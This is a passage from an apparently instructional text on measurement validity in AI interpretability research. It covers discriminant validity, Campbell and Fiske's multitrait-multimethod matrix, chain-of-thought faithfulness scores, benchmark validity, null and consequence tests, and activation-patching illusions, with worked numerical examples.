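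Klein and colleagues tested three complexity metrics that hardly ever disagreed but probably share a flaw. All three rated the compact heat maps of methods such as Grad-CAM as more complex than maps of scattered dots, although the heat maps look simpler to people. The metrics treat every pixel separately, so a single blob of 400 neighbouring pixels counts as more complex than 50 scattered specks. Klein and colleagues suspect that this approach works for the tiny images that other researchers used when they introduced the metrics, but fails for larger ones.

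Insertion has a similar problem, so its steady rankings are weak evidence of convergence. The rankings changed much less than Deletion's when Picard and colleagues tried 11 baselines, but 80% of the Insertion score came from steps where the image was still unlike anything in the training data. Whatever the baseline, the metric therefore gives the best scores to the saliency method that gets the network out of that unfamiliar state fastest. None of the existing baselines they tested both removed information well and kept the images normal. For most of the baselines, the network confidently recognised objects in an image made of the baseline alone.

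Repeating the comparison on a matched null can help reveal a shared bias. For example, a researcher could compare detection and fuzzing scores on features from a network with random weights, where Heap and colleagues found high scores for features that merely respond to a particular word. If the two scores agree as well there as they do on the trained network, their agreement may only reflect how easy some words are to recognise.

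## Discriminant validity and the multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two faithfulness scores can agree because both depend on the length of the chain of thought. More agreement between such scores won't reveal this shared dependence, so the researcher also needs evidence of discriminant validity, which rules out rival explanations (rivals), the other properties that could have produced the same scores.

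### Common rivals

| Rival | How it affects scores | Cases that separate it from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | A model that already knows the answer gives it whatever happens to the reasoning | Right answers with invented reasoning, wrong answers with honest reasoning |
| Model confidence | Small edits hardly move an answer that the model is sure of | Questions that the model answers confidently, but only after working them out |
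| Token frequency | A feature that responds to one rare word is easy to describe | One word with two meanings, such as "bank" |
| Activation size | Removing a component with large outputs disturbs everything after it | In a simple network, doubling a neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights, which leaves the function unchanged |
| Explanation length | More steps give more chances of finding a bad one | The same reasoning padded with true but irrelevant sentences |

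A matched comparison holds the rival variable constant. To rule out accuracy, for example, a researcher can compare a measure's scores on faithful and unfaithful chains of thought among correct answers only, and then among wrong answers only. Accuracy doesn't vary within either group, so it can't explain a difference in scores within that group.

Partial correlation makes a similar adjustment by formula. For a score X, a criterion Y and a rival Z,

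partial r = (r_XY − r_XZ × r_YZ) / √((1 − r_XZ²)(1 − r_YZ²))

Suppose a faithfulness score and human ratings correlate at 0.64 across models, and each correlates at 0.8 with accuracy. The numerator of their partial correlation, controlling for accuracy, is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, so accuracy accounts for the whole correlation.

This works only if the researcher measures the rival well. If the accuracy figures come from so few questions that their reliability is 0.5, noise lowers both correlations with accuracy from 0.8 to 0.57, and the partial correlation is (0.64 − 0.32)/(1 − 0.32) = 0.47. The score then appears to be substantially related to faithfulness after adjusting for accuracy, even though it isn't. Adjustment can also remove too much. Hard problems may need longer reasoning and make the model depend on it more, so adjusting for length would remove some of the real dependence.

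The most decisive evidence comes from cases where the target and the rival predict opposite results, like those in the table's last column. These cases are rare in ordinary data, so researchers usually have to search for or build them.

### A faithfulness score that follows accuracy

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues measured the faithfulness of chains of thought by how often a model gives the same answer with and without one. They argued that a model whose answer stays the same probably didn't need the reasoning, so they counted a high rate of matching answers as unfaithful. By this measure, faithfulness in one family of proprietary models rose with size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell.

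Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the measurement on three families of open models and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They found a similar pattern in some of the models, but also a flaw in the score. Some small models tended to choose the same letter whatever the question. Such a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and therefore looks unfaithful, when it is only bad at the task. To correct for this, they divided by how often the model kept the same letter after they shuffled the options:

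normalised unfaithfulness = (rate of same answer with and without reasoning) / (rate of same letter after shuffling)

Accuracy explained almost none of the variation in the original score (R² = 0.025) but most of the variation in the corrected one (R² = 0.740), with more accurate models looking less faithful. Bentham and colleagues don't accept that better models must have less faithful explanations, and they caution against using the score.

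Simple arithmetic accounts for some of this link. Two correct answers to the same question are the same answer. A model that is right 90% of the time both with and without reasoning must therefore agree with itself on at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 80% of questions, however it uses its reasoning. The correction adds a second link, because an accurate model follows the right option to its new letter. Here are three invented models answering questions with four options:

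| Model | Same answer with and without reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Always right | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4.0 |

A model that always chose the same wrong option, wherever it appeared, would also score 4.0, so the corrected score measures consistency. In practice, the consistent models are also the accurate ones.

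A correlation with accuracy still doesn't prove that the score is invalid, because the two properties might really be related. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may store in their weights what smaller models have to write out. If so, the larger models need their written reasoning less, and the score measures that need, although researchers had interpreted it as measuring use. A model can use reasoning it doesn't need, as a person might work through a sum whose answer they could have recalled.

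### Accuracy and faithfulness in single answers

A correlation across models can't show whether accuracy also distorts judgements of individual answers. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, examined this with the human labels from FaithCoT-Bench:

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 682 | 107 | 14% |
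| Wrong answers | 281 | 233 | 45% |

The human annotators found more unfaithful reasoning behind wrong answers, whereas the corrected version of Lanham's score finds more in accurate models.

Because the labels are so lopsided, a detector that uses only whether the answer is wrong does fairly well. Its AUROC for identifying unfaithful chains of thought was 0.696 on the 633 chains for which all the features were available. None of the purpose-built metrics scored higher. The best of them, which removes the reasoning steps one at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability, scored 0.651, but only after Angdembay and colleagues reversed it so that a larger change counted as a sign of unfaithfulness. A language model that judged the reasoning without seeing the correct answer scored 0.771.

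They then made the matched comparison:

| Detector | All answers | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.696 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Step removal, reversed | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Language model as judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

Within each group, the answers are either all correct or all wrong, so the accuracy detector falls to chance. The judge stays above chance in both groups, so it isn't just detecting wrong answers, although it does much worse on the wrong answers, where most of the unfaithful reasoning is. Step removal retains some signal for correct answers but had no detectable signal for wrong ones in the study.

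Step removal gives unfaithful reasoning higher scores than faithful reasoning, probably because a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step. Among correct answers, removing a step changed the answer's probability by an average of 0.230 when the reasoning was faithful and 0.405 when it was not. Like Lanham's score, the metric measures how much the answer depends on the written steps.

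Length could explain the results for only some of the metrics. The number of steps that don't follow from earlier ones helped identify unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers, but their share of all steps did not. The total number of steps showed the same pattern as the number that don't follow. Step removal remained informative after Angdembay and colleagues adjusted for length.

The human labels may have a similar problem. Annotators who noticed a wrong answer might have read the reasoning more critically, which would inflate the 45%. This bias would affect comparisons within one group less, which is another reason to prefer them.

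### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Ruling out rivals one at a time works when the researcher can name them. The multitrait-multimethod matrix can also reveal bias from a measuring procedure that nobody has identified. It requires at least two properties, which psychologists call traits, and at least two methods, with every method applied to every trait. These values come from a made-up example by Campbell and Fiske, cut down here to two traits and two methods:

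| | A, method 1 | B, method 1 | A, method 2 | B, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, method 1 | (0.89) | | | |
| B, method 1 | 0.51 | (0.89) | | |
| A, method 2 | 0.57 | 0.22 | (0.93) | |
| B, method 2 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.68 | (0.94) |

The matrix contains four kinds of value:

- **Same trait, same method.** The values in brackets are reliabilities and form the reliability diagonal.
- **Same trait, different methods.** The two values of 0.57 form the validity diagonal.
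- **Different traits, same method.** These are 0.51 and 0.68, which Campbell and Fiske call heterotrait-monomethod values.
- **Different traits, different methods.** These are the two values of 0.22, called heterotrait-heteromethod values.

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions, of which the first concerns convergent validity and the rest discriminant validity:

1. The values on the validity diagonal are significantly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
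2. Each of them is higher than the values in its row and column that share neither trait nor method.
3. Each is also higher than the correlations of the same measures with other traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods are used. If A is closer to B than to C under one method, it should be under the others too.

In the example, 0.57 exceeds 0.22. It also exceeds 0.51, so method 1 meets condition 3, but method 2 fails it because 0.57 is below 0.68. Campbell and Fiske thought this failure was typical of psychological tests. Condition 4 needs at least three traits, because two traits have only one correlation between them, which is too few to form a pattern. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to quantify condition 4 by listing the correlations among the traits separately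 for each method and then correlating the lists.

In a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel. The wheel's reliabilities were 0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst. Given that much measurement error, the highest correlation to expect was about √(0.83 × 0.92) = 0.87, so the wheel evidently didn't distinguish hunger from thirst at all.

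A single correlation can also seem to confirm a theory that the full matrix contradicts. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes to fathers and to bosses correlated at 0.64, which suggests a general attitude to authority. But the interview and checklist measures of attitudes to bosses correlated at −0.10. The interview scores for bosses may have reflected little more than how people respond to interviews.

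### An invented matrix for two circuits

Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Theory*, part of a web guide to testing claims about circuits, adapts the matrix by treating circuits as the traits and ways of finding them as the methods. According to the guide, the two methods can be activation patching and an analysis of the weights, but not zero ablation and mean ablation, which differ only in whether they replace activity with zero or with its average and so could fail in the same way.

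In the following invented example, a researcher uses two methods to score how important each component of a network is for two tasks, A and B. Patching copies a component's activity from a run on one input into a run on another and records the change in the output. The other method estimates importance from the weights alone. Each value is a correlation between two sets of scores across components.

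| | A, patching | B, patching | A, weights | B, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, patching | – | | | |
| B, patching | 0.71 | – | | |
| A, weights | 0.62 | 0.20 | – | |
| B, weights | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.30 | – |

Scores from the two methods correlate reasonably well for the same task (0.62 and 0.58), and much more strongly than scores that share neither task nor method (0.20). The weight scores also meet condition 3, because 0.62 and 0.58 exceed the correlation between weight scores for the two tasks (0.30). The patching scores fail condition 3, because patching scores for task A correlate more strongly with patching scores for task B (0.71) than with weight scores for task A (0.62).

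One explanation is method variance, meaning that patching may give certain components high scores whatever the task. The other is that tasks A and B share components. The rest of the matrix helps to distinguish between these explanations, because shared components should also raise the correlations that involve weights.

Suppose that a patching score is the sum of the component's real role in the task, an effect that patching has on every task, and noise. Let t and s be the shares of the variance due to the real role and to patching, let u be the share of the weight scores' variance due to the real role, and let ρ be the correlation between the components' real roles in A and B. If patching and weights have no bias in common, then

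same task, different methods: √(t × u) = 0.60 (the average of 0.62 and 0.58)

different tasks, different methods: ρ × √(t × u) = 0.20

different tasks, both patching: ρ × t + s = 0.71

Dividing the second equation by the first gives ρ = 1/3. The shares t and s can't add up to more than 1, so t + (0.71 − t/3) ≤ 1, which means t is at most 0.435. Shared components then contribute at most 0.435/3 = 0.145 of the 0.71, and patching contributes at least 0.565. On these assumptions, most of the resemblance is method variance.

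The weak assumption is that an analysis of the weights would detect the shared components. It might miss a component that serves both tasks but only becomes active in certain contexts, and the formula would then wrongly put a real overlap down to patching. Further experiments can separate the two explanations:

- **Add a task that should share nothing with A.** If its patching scores also correlate at about 0.7 with A's, the resemblance comes from patching. If they hardly correlate, A and B probably do share components.
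- **Use a positive control.** Build a network with separate, known circuits for the two tasks. If patching still gives a correlation near 0.7, it is producing an overlap that isn't there.
- **Adjust for a suspected rival.** If the size of a component's output correlates at 0.8 with both sets of patching scores, the partial correlation between them is (0.71 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64) = 0.19. Size would then explain most of the resemblance, though a component might be large because both tasks rely on it.

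The researcher should also check that 0.71 is reliably higher than 0.62. If the components are the 144 attention heads of a small language model, a standard test for two correlations that share a variable gives p ≈ 0.17, even if we treat the heads as independent. This difference would need about 290 components to be significant at the 5% level.

*Measurement Theory* adds a requirement, not made by Campbell and Fiske, that correlations between different circuits be higher when the method is the same than when it differs. This should not be a condition for validity, because a method with no method variance would make the two correlations about equal and so fail.

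### Measures of concept explanations

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, applied the matrix to scores for concepts found inside language models. They took 100 concepts from individual neurons and 100 from a sparse autoencoder, all in a middle layer of Pythia-70M. They wanted to measure two properties of each concept:

- Faithfulness, by which they mean how much the model's output changes when they disturb the concept. They either nudged the activations slightly in the concept's direction or removed the concept altogether. They then measured the change in the model's prediction error, in its whole set of predictions, or in its score for one token.
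- Readability, which is how easily people can understand the concept. Most of their measures compute how similar in meaning the words are that activate the concept, or that the concept makes the model more likely to produce.

They first dropped four measures whose reliability fell below 0.9. One, a language model's score for a written description of the concept, changed too much when they repeated the measurement. The other three, one measure of faithfulness and two of readability, varied too much between batches of text.

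Among the remaining measures, faithfulness measures correlated with each other at about 0.5 on average, and with readability measures at 0.0 to 0.3. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the measures distinguish the two properties, and they found similar results in other layers and in GPT-2. Faithfulness measures agreed more when they shared a way of disturbing the concept or measuring the output, so some of the 0.5 is probably method variance. Scores for the predicted token and the correct token agreed especially well, partly because a well-trained model often predicts the correct token.

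The results broadly meet condition 2 but can't test condition 3, because no method measured both properties. All the faithfulness measures disturb the model, and all the surviving readability measures compare words. A low correlation between them could therefore reflect a difference between the properties or only a difference between the procedures. The sparse autoencoder's concepts scored higher on average than the neurons on the measures the team compared. If the correlations pool both kinds of concept, this difference alone could raise them.

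A fully crossed design can detect problems that this one can't. In *Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used three experts' ratings of the coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance of summaries from 17 models. Every expert rated every quality, so the experts could serve as the methods. Different experts' ratings of coherence correlated at 0.69 to 0.81, but the same expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated at 0.65 to 0.71. The experts evidently didn't separate the two qualities very well.

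Xiao and colleagues also tested G-Eval, which asks a language model to grade each quality. Its coherence grade correlated more strongly with the experts' ratings of fluency (0.75) than with their ratings of coherence (0.65). Interpretability researchers who ask one language model to grade several properties of an explanation should expect the same problem. They could test for it by having at least two judges grade every property.

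### Fifty-six AI benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* adapted the method to tests of whole models. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, and correlated the benchmarks' rankings of the models. The main analysis used 48 benchmarks, after excluding four that barely separated the models and four whose results depended too much on answer format.

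Capability benchmarks agreed with each other, but benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as well as benchmarks for the same one. The paper checked this by predicting individual answers, using either one ability score per model for both benchmarks in a pair or a separate score for each. Separate scores raised AUROC by 0.011 on average for a knowledge benchmark paired with a reasoning benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. By this test, the benchmarks don't distinguish knowledge from reasoning.

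Many safety benchmarks failed the earlier test of convergence. Benchmarks for bias often had near-zero or negative correlations with each other, as did benchmarks for refusing harmful requests. Each concept may have several parts that needn't correlate, so the paper doesn't treat the low correlations as proof that the benchmarks are bad.

Sharing a format often made benchmark scores agree more than sharing a concept did. Scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed better than scores for gender bias from two different benchmarks. In another comparison, across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the paper predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlate from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When the paper defined format only by whether a language model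 did the scoring, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

The paper also tested whether some benchmarks carry the wrong label, by comparing a benchmark's average correlation with its own group to its average correlation with another group. BBQ is a set of questions about stereotypes. In one, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. On average, BBQ's accuracy score had a correlation 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

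The adaptation is imperfect. Nobody designed these benchmarks to cross every concept with every format, so the effects of concept and format can't be fully separated. Researchers also had to assign the concepts from vague descriptions, and a low correlation within a group may mean that the benchmarks were grouped badly. General ability affects scores on almost every benchmark, and the paper did not remove its effect before comparing concepts. It suggests that later work do this by subtracting the main dimension of variation in the scores.

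A negative correlation between two benchmarks does not by itself show that they measure different concepts. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal ranked them in nearly opposite orders. The paper treats refusal and over-refusal as distinct concepts, and prediction improved most for such pairs when each benchmark had its own ability score. But a single tendency to refuse would also produce opposite rankings. The paper's shared score assumes that models that do better on one benchmark also do better on the other, so it fits such pairs badly even if one tendency explains both.

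### Correlated properties and small samples

If two properties are related, a good measure of one will correlate with a good measure of the other. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. By one estimate, 61% of the reliable variation was common to all the scores, 21.5% came from the type of question and 11.5% from the subject. We can't tell from the data whether the 61% came from real competence, such as experience in a workshop, or from the multiple-choice format that all the questions shared.

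Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend including at least two properties that should be unrelated. For a network, one of them could be a task with no plausible connection to the others. They also point out that discriminant validity is established only for the properties tested. A truth probe whose output doesn't vary with sentence length may still vary with how common the statement is on the internet.

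Selecting cases can also distort the matrix. If a researcher keeps only the features with the highest activations, activation size will vary less in the sample, and its correlations with the other measures will usually shrink. Activation size will then look like a less plausible alternative explanation for the scores than it is.

Small samples make the comparisons in the matrix very uncertain. With 17 models, an observed correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 0.88, so it gives little evidence that the true correlation is higher than another observed at 0.50. Models from one developer are also not independent. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* accounted for this by resampling whole model families (it had 31) instead of single models. Researchers who correlate scores across components have the same problem, because heads in one layer may resemble each other.

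Factor models are meant to split each score into trait, method and noise with explicit equations, as the hand calculation did for the invented matrix. They need a lot of data. For two traits and two methods, a model that allows for correlated traits and correlated methods has ten unknowns: a trait weight and a method weight for each of the four scores, plus the two correlations. The matrix has only six correlations, so the model has no unique solution. The hand calculation avoided this problem by assuming that both tasks behave alike and that the methods share no bias. With three traits and three methods, the model has 24 unknowns and the matrix has 36 correlations.

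Even then, the estimation often fails. Marsh and colleagues report that the most general model frequently reaches no solution or returns an impossible one, such as a negative variance, even on data simulated to fit it. Simpler versions are more stable but restrict how methods can affect the scores, and experts disagree about which to use. Marsh and colleagues instead measure each combination of trait and method with several questions, estimate the correlations with measurement error removed, and check whether they meet Campbell and Fiske's conditions. They illustrate this approach with data from 18,047 students.

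A factor model can fit well and still show poor discrimination between properties. Xiao and colleagues found that a model with four separate factors fitted the experts' ratings almost perfectly, yet its factors for coherence and relevance were highly correlated. Factor models are most useful for studies that score hundreds of independent cases on at least three properties by at least three methods, which few interpretability studies do. The rest would do better to publish the whole matrix with reliabilities and confidence intervals, so that readers can check the conditions themselves.

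## What passing a necessary check establishes

A measure that tracks its target should pass the checks described so far, so a failure counts heavily against it. How much a pass counts in its favor depends on how often measures that don't track their target would also pass. Fever is a similar check for malaria, since nearly everyone with malaria has one, but most fevers have other causes.

### How often would a bad measure pass?

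Suppose a researcher thinks at first that a new measure has a 0.30 chance of tracking its target, and that a tracking measure would pass the check 95% of the time. Let f be the chance that a measure that doesn't track would pass. Bayes' rule gives

P(tracks, given a pass) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × f)

| f | Probability of tracking after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.05 |
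| 5% | 0.89 | 0.02 |

After passing the easy check, the measure is still more likely to be wrong than right. A failure is damning in both cases.

Suppose the measure has passed the easy check and faces a second one, which a tracking measure would again pass 95% of the time. If only 5% of the bad measures that passed the first check would pass the second, another pass raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.93. But if the two checks miss the same faults, so that 95% of those bad measures pass again, the probability stays at 0.40, and ten more checks of the same kind would not change it. For example, SSIM and rank correlation both give good scores to a saliency method that outputs random noise, so passing the weight-randomization test under both is hardly better evidence than passing it under one.

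Researchers have to estimate f, the rate at which cases that lack the property pass the check, by running the check on such cases. These cases cover only the kinds of failure that somebody thought of. The Monte Carlo test, for instance, guarantees a limit on false positives only under the null hypothesis that the researcher chose.

### Testing the acceptance rules

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how often common rules for accepting a finding, which it calls guards, let bad findings through. It paired each guard with a consequence test, which checks something that should also be true if the claim is right. The study covered four kinds of discovery in physics and two kinds of claim about neural networks.

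| Claim | Guard | What the guard wrongly accepted | Consequence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few variables summarise a physical system | They predict their own future | A constant, on 124 of 129 chaotic systems | The summary preserves quantities chosen beforehand |
| Some of a theory's parameters are redundant | Changing them everywhere at once alters no measurement | Four symmetries that carry conserved quantities | Changing them at single points alters nothing either |
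| A conservation law carries over to a second system | A linear map makes the systems' measurements match | 2 of 6 systems with a deliberately broken symmetry | The second system's own dynamics conserve the quantity |
| Something unseen carries off a conserved quantity | The imbalance is statistically significant | Small calibration errors | The imbalance is more than three times the measurement noise |
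| A map links the representations of two networks | R² on new data, or CKA, is above 0.5 | 12 of 20 null cases in language models, 12 of 15 in protein models | A change carried across the map has the same effect in both networks |
| A sparse autoencoder feature stands for a word | The word is over four times as common where the feature is active | None of 16 null cases | Removing the feature harms predictions of that word most |

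The constant in the first row is the clearest failure. It reduces every state of a system to zero, so it predicts its own future perfectly but contains no information about the system. The consequence test rejected it on all 129 systems. However, no genuine summary passed on those systems either, so these results don't show that the two tests together can recognise a good one. Better evidence comes from 24 simpler systems with known answers. The guard alone accepted 47 of 72 empty summaries on these systems, while the two tests together rejected all 72 and accepted all 24 correct summaries.

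The guard for maps between networks failed for a similar reason. CKA compares two sets of activations, and the map doesn't appear in its formula, so more data can't fix the problem. Randomly rotating the map made its predictions much worse (R² fell to about −0.96) but didn't change CKA. R² does depend on the map, and alone it would have accepted only 2 of the 20 null cases in language models, so most of the false acceptances came from letting a map pass on either score.

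The consequence test for maps changes the first model's activations at one position, carries the change through the map into the second model, and correlates the effects on the two models' outputs. Genuine maps had a median correlation of 0.80, and the null cases were close to zero. A consequence test evidently needs its own controls, because an earlier version of this one scored a control made of random tokens at 0.70 and the genuine map at 0.39. That version overwrote the activations at every position, which pushed both models towards the same common words.

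### A guard that rejected every null

The last guard in the table seems to have worked. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and paired each feature with the next word that was most over-represented where the feature was active. Their nulls were a random direction, a feature with its coordinates scrambled, a feature with heavy noise added, and a feature that was almost never active. The guard rejected all 16 nulls.

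These nulls were easy to reject. None scored above 1.2, and the threshold was 4. The real features used to make the scrambled and noisy versions scored 137 or more. Even if the 16 nulls had been a random sample of meaningless features, zero passes would be compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 17%. In the Bayes example, an f of 17% lowers the probability after a pass from 0.89 to 0.71.

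For the consequence test, the researchers took the 150 highest-scoring features from each layer and subtracted each feature's contribution from the activations, using texts that had played no part in choosing the word. They then computed

S = (ΔL_word − ΔL_other) / standard error of the difference

ΔL_word is the rise in prediction error where the word comes next, and ΔL_other is the rise everywhere else. A feature counted as supported if S was above 1.96 and predictions of its word got worse. Each feature had up to three controls from the same layer, which were active about as often and as strongly as the feature but were associated with other words.

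The consequence test supported 45% of the 405 testable features, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 29 to 58 percentage points. The guard therefore picks out features with real effects, but more than half of the features it accepted failed the test.

Those failures could mean that the features lack the effect or that the test missed it, and the positive control was meant to show which. For each word, the researchers removed the direction that most increases the model's score for that word, which should damage predictions of that word more than predictions of other words.

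| Model and layer | Features supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 55% | 19% |

The control worked in Pythia-160M, where the test detected 90% of the control directions but supported only 40% of the features. If the test missed real features at the same rate, the true share would be about 0.40/0.90 = 44%, so insensitivity would explain little of the shortfall. But 90% is probably too high an estimate of the test's sensitivity to real features. The researchers kept the control only where fewer than 10% of cases had the wrong sign, and they judged this by the same score they used for detection. Real features may also have weaker effects than directions chosen for their influence.

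In Pythia-410M, removing the direction often damaged other predictions more than those of the intended word, in 93% of cases at layer 8. Because this positive control failed to produce a known effect, it can't be used to judge how sensitive the test is in that model. There is still good evidence for the features that passed, because hardly any matched controls did. The features that failed are unresolved.

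The share of features that pass depends on which consequence the researchers test. In a second intervention, they activated features where they were normally inactive, and 65% helped predict their word, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the removal test. Counting either result as support raises the total to 70%, but the second test had no matched controls.

The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance but changed it after the first run, which gave 46% for features and 7% for controls. They disclose the changes, which barely affected the main result. They also excluded 191 features whose words were too rare in the test texts, and this matters more, because counting those features as unsupported would lower the 45% to 31%.

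### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Some procedures pass because they have enough freedom to fit almost anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined a popular way to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In the indirect-object task, for example, the model should complete "Ann and Bob went out. Bob gave a drink to" with "Ann". One candidate algorithm first works out whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and then names the other. The test of this claim has four steps:

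1. Run the network on two texts and record the activations of one layer.
2. Convert both sets of activations into new coordinates with an invertible function, called an alignment map. Some of these coordinates are supposed to hold the algorithm's intermediate result.
3. Copy those coordinates from the second text into the first, convert back, and let the network finish.
4. Compare its answer with the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

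Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of matching answers. Nobody knows in advance where the network stores the intermediate result, so researchers train the map to maximize this accuracy.

Most researchers restrict the map to linear functions such as rotations, but the theory behind the test doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that without a restriction, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, some map matches the two perfectly. Their main conditions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct, that each layer can be set to produce any of the outputs, and that the network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables. If activations identify the input, a map can work like a look-up table. It can keep the mixed coordinates from step 3 distinct from any that occur in a normal run, so it can convert them into whatever activations produce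 the required answer.

The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, so the evidence on random networks comes from the experiments. With a flexible map, Pythia models with random weights could be matched to the indirect-object algorithm with 100% accuracy. Trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters could also be matched to it, though less well, and neither can do the task. On a simpler task, deciding whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, a random network could be matched with over 80% accuracy.

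The choice of map also changes what researchers conclude about a trained network. On the simpler task, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first, but this difference disappeared with flexible maps. Only the linear results therefore seem to show where the network holds the intermediate result.

The maps were limited in what they could learn. Accuracy on the indirect-object task was low when the test texts used names absent from the training texts. On the simpler task, accuracy for one of three algorithms stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small.

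For flexible maps like these, f is close to 1 unless the researcher tests them on new names. Linear maps did better, since their accuracy rose roughly in step with Pythia-410M's own performance during training, whereas the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal argument for linear maps. A researcher can still fit the same kind of map to a random network and report both accuracies, much as Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on a meaningless task.

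### Patches that create their own effect

An intervention can also change a model's output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its hidden layer is h = (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The number travels through h₃. The unit h₁ also holds x but is disconnected from the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always 0.

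Patching along a direction v copies only the part of the activations that lies along v. Suppose we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden layer changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Of this, 1 comes from h₃, which the patch left unchanged, and 4 comes from h₂, which no ordinary input activates. The direction appears to carry the number only because it combines h₁, which differs between the runs, with h₂, which affects the output.

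Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small doing the indirect-object task. They trained a direction in one MLP layer, which processes each token separately, so that patching along that direction would make the model act as if the two names had swapped places. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to the task. They also did this in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the average fall in the correct name's lead over the wrong name in the model's output. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name tends to come out ahead.

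| What the team patched | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the residual stream behaves like a real carrier of the information. The direction in the MLP layer loses most of its effect without its component that cannot influence the output, and patching the entire layer slightly favors the correct name. Makelov and colleagues used new names, objects and sentence templates throughout their tests, but this didn't expose the problem.

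The layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, with the patch disturbing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so finding such a direction is poor evidence about what the layer learned.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that information can be spread over directions that are partly disconnected from the output, so finding a disconnected part is not evidence against a direction. To show this, they apply the removal test to h₃ in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the number. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5,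 so the test wrongly rejects h₃.

This calculation leaves the shortened vector at its new length, although the patching formula assumes a length of 1. If we rescale the vector to length 1, the output is 5, but the dormant direction then gives 5 as well, because this network's output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and every connected part lies along it. The removal test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, with or without rescaling. GPT-2's MLP layer has hundreds of output dimensions, so this problem may not arise there.

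Wu and colleagues also object that flipping 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, when their own studies often reach accuracies around 85%. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to a task like this one, so a single component that removes almost half of the preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer. They concede that the labels in the small network are partly arbitrary, since rotating the hidden layer can make the dormant direction look like the real carrier. But they argue that such a rotation in a real model would have to mix components with different functions.

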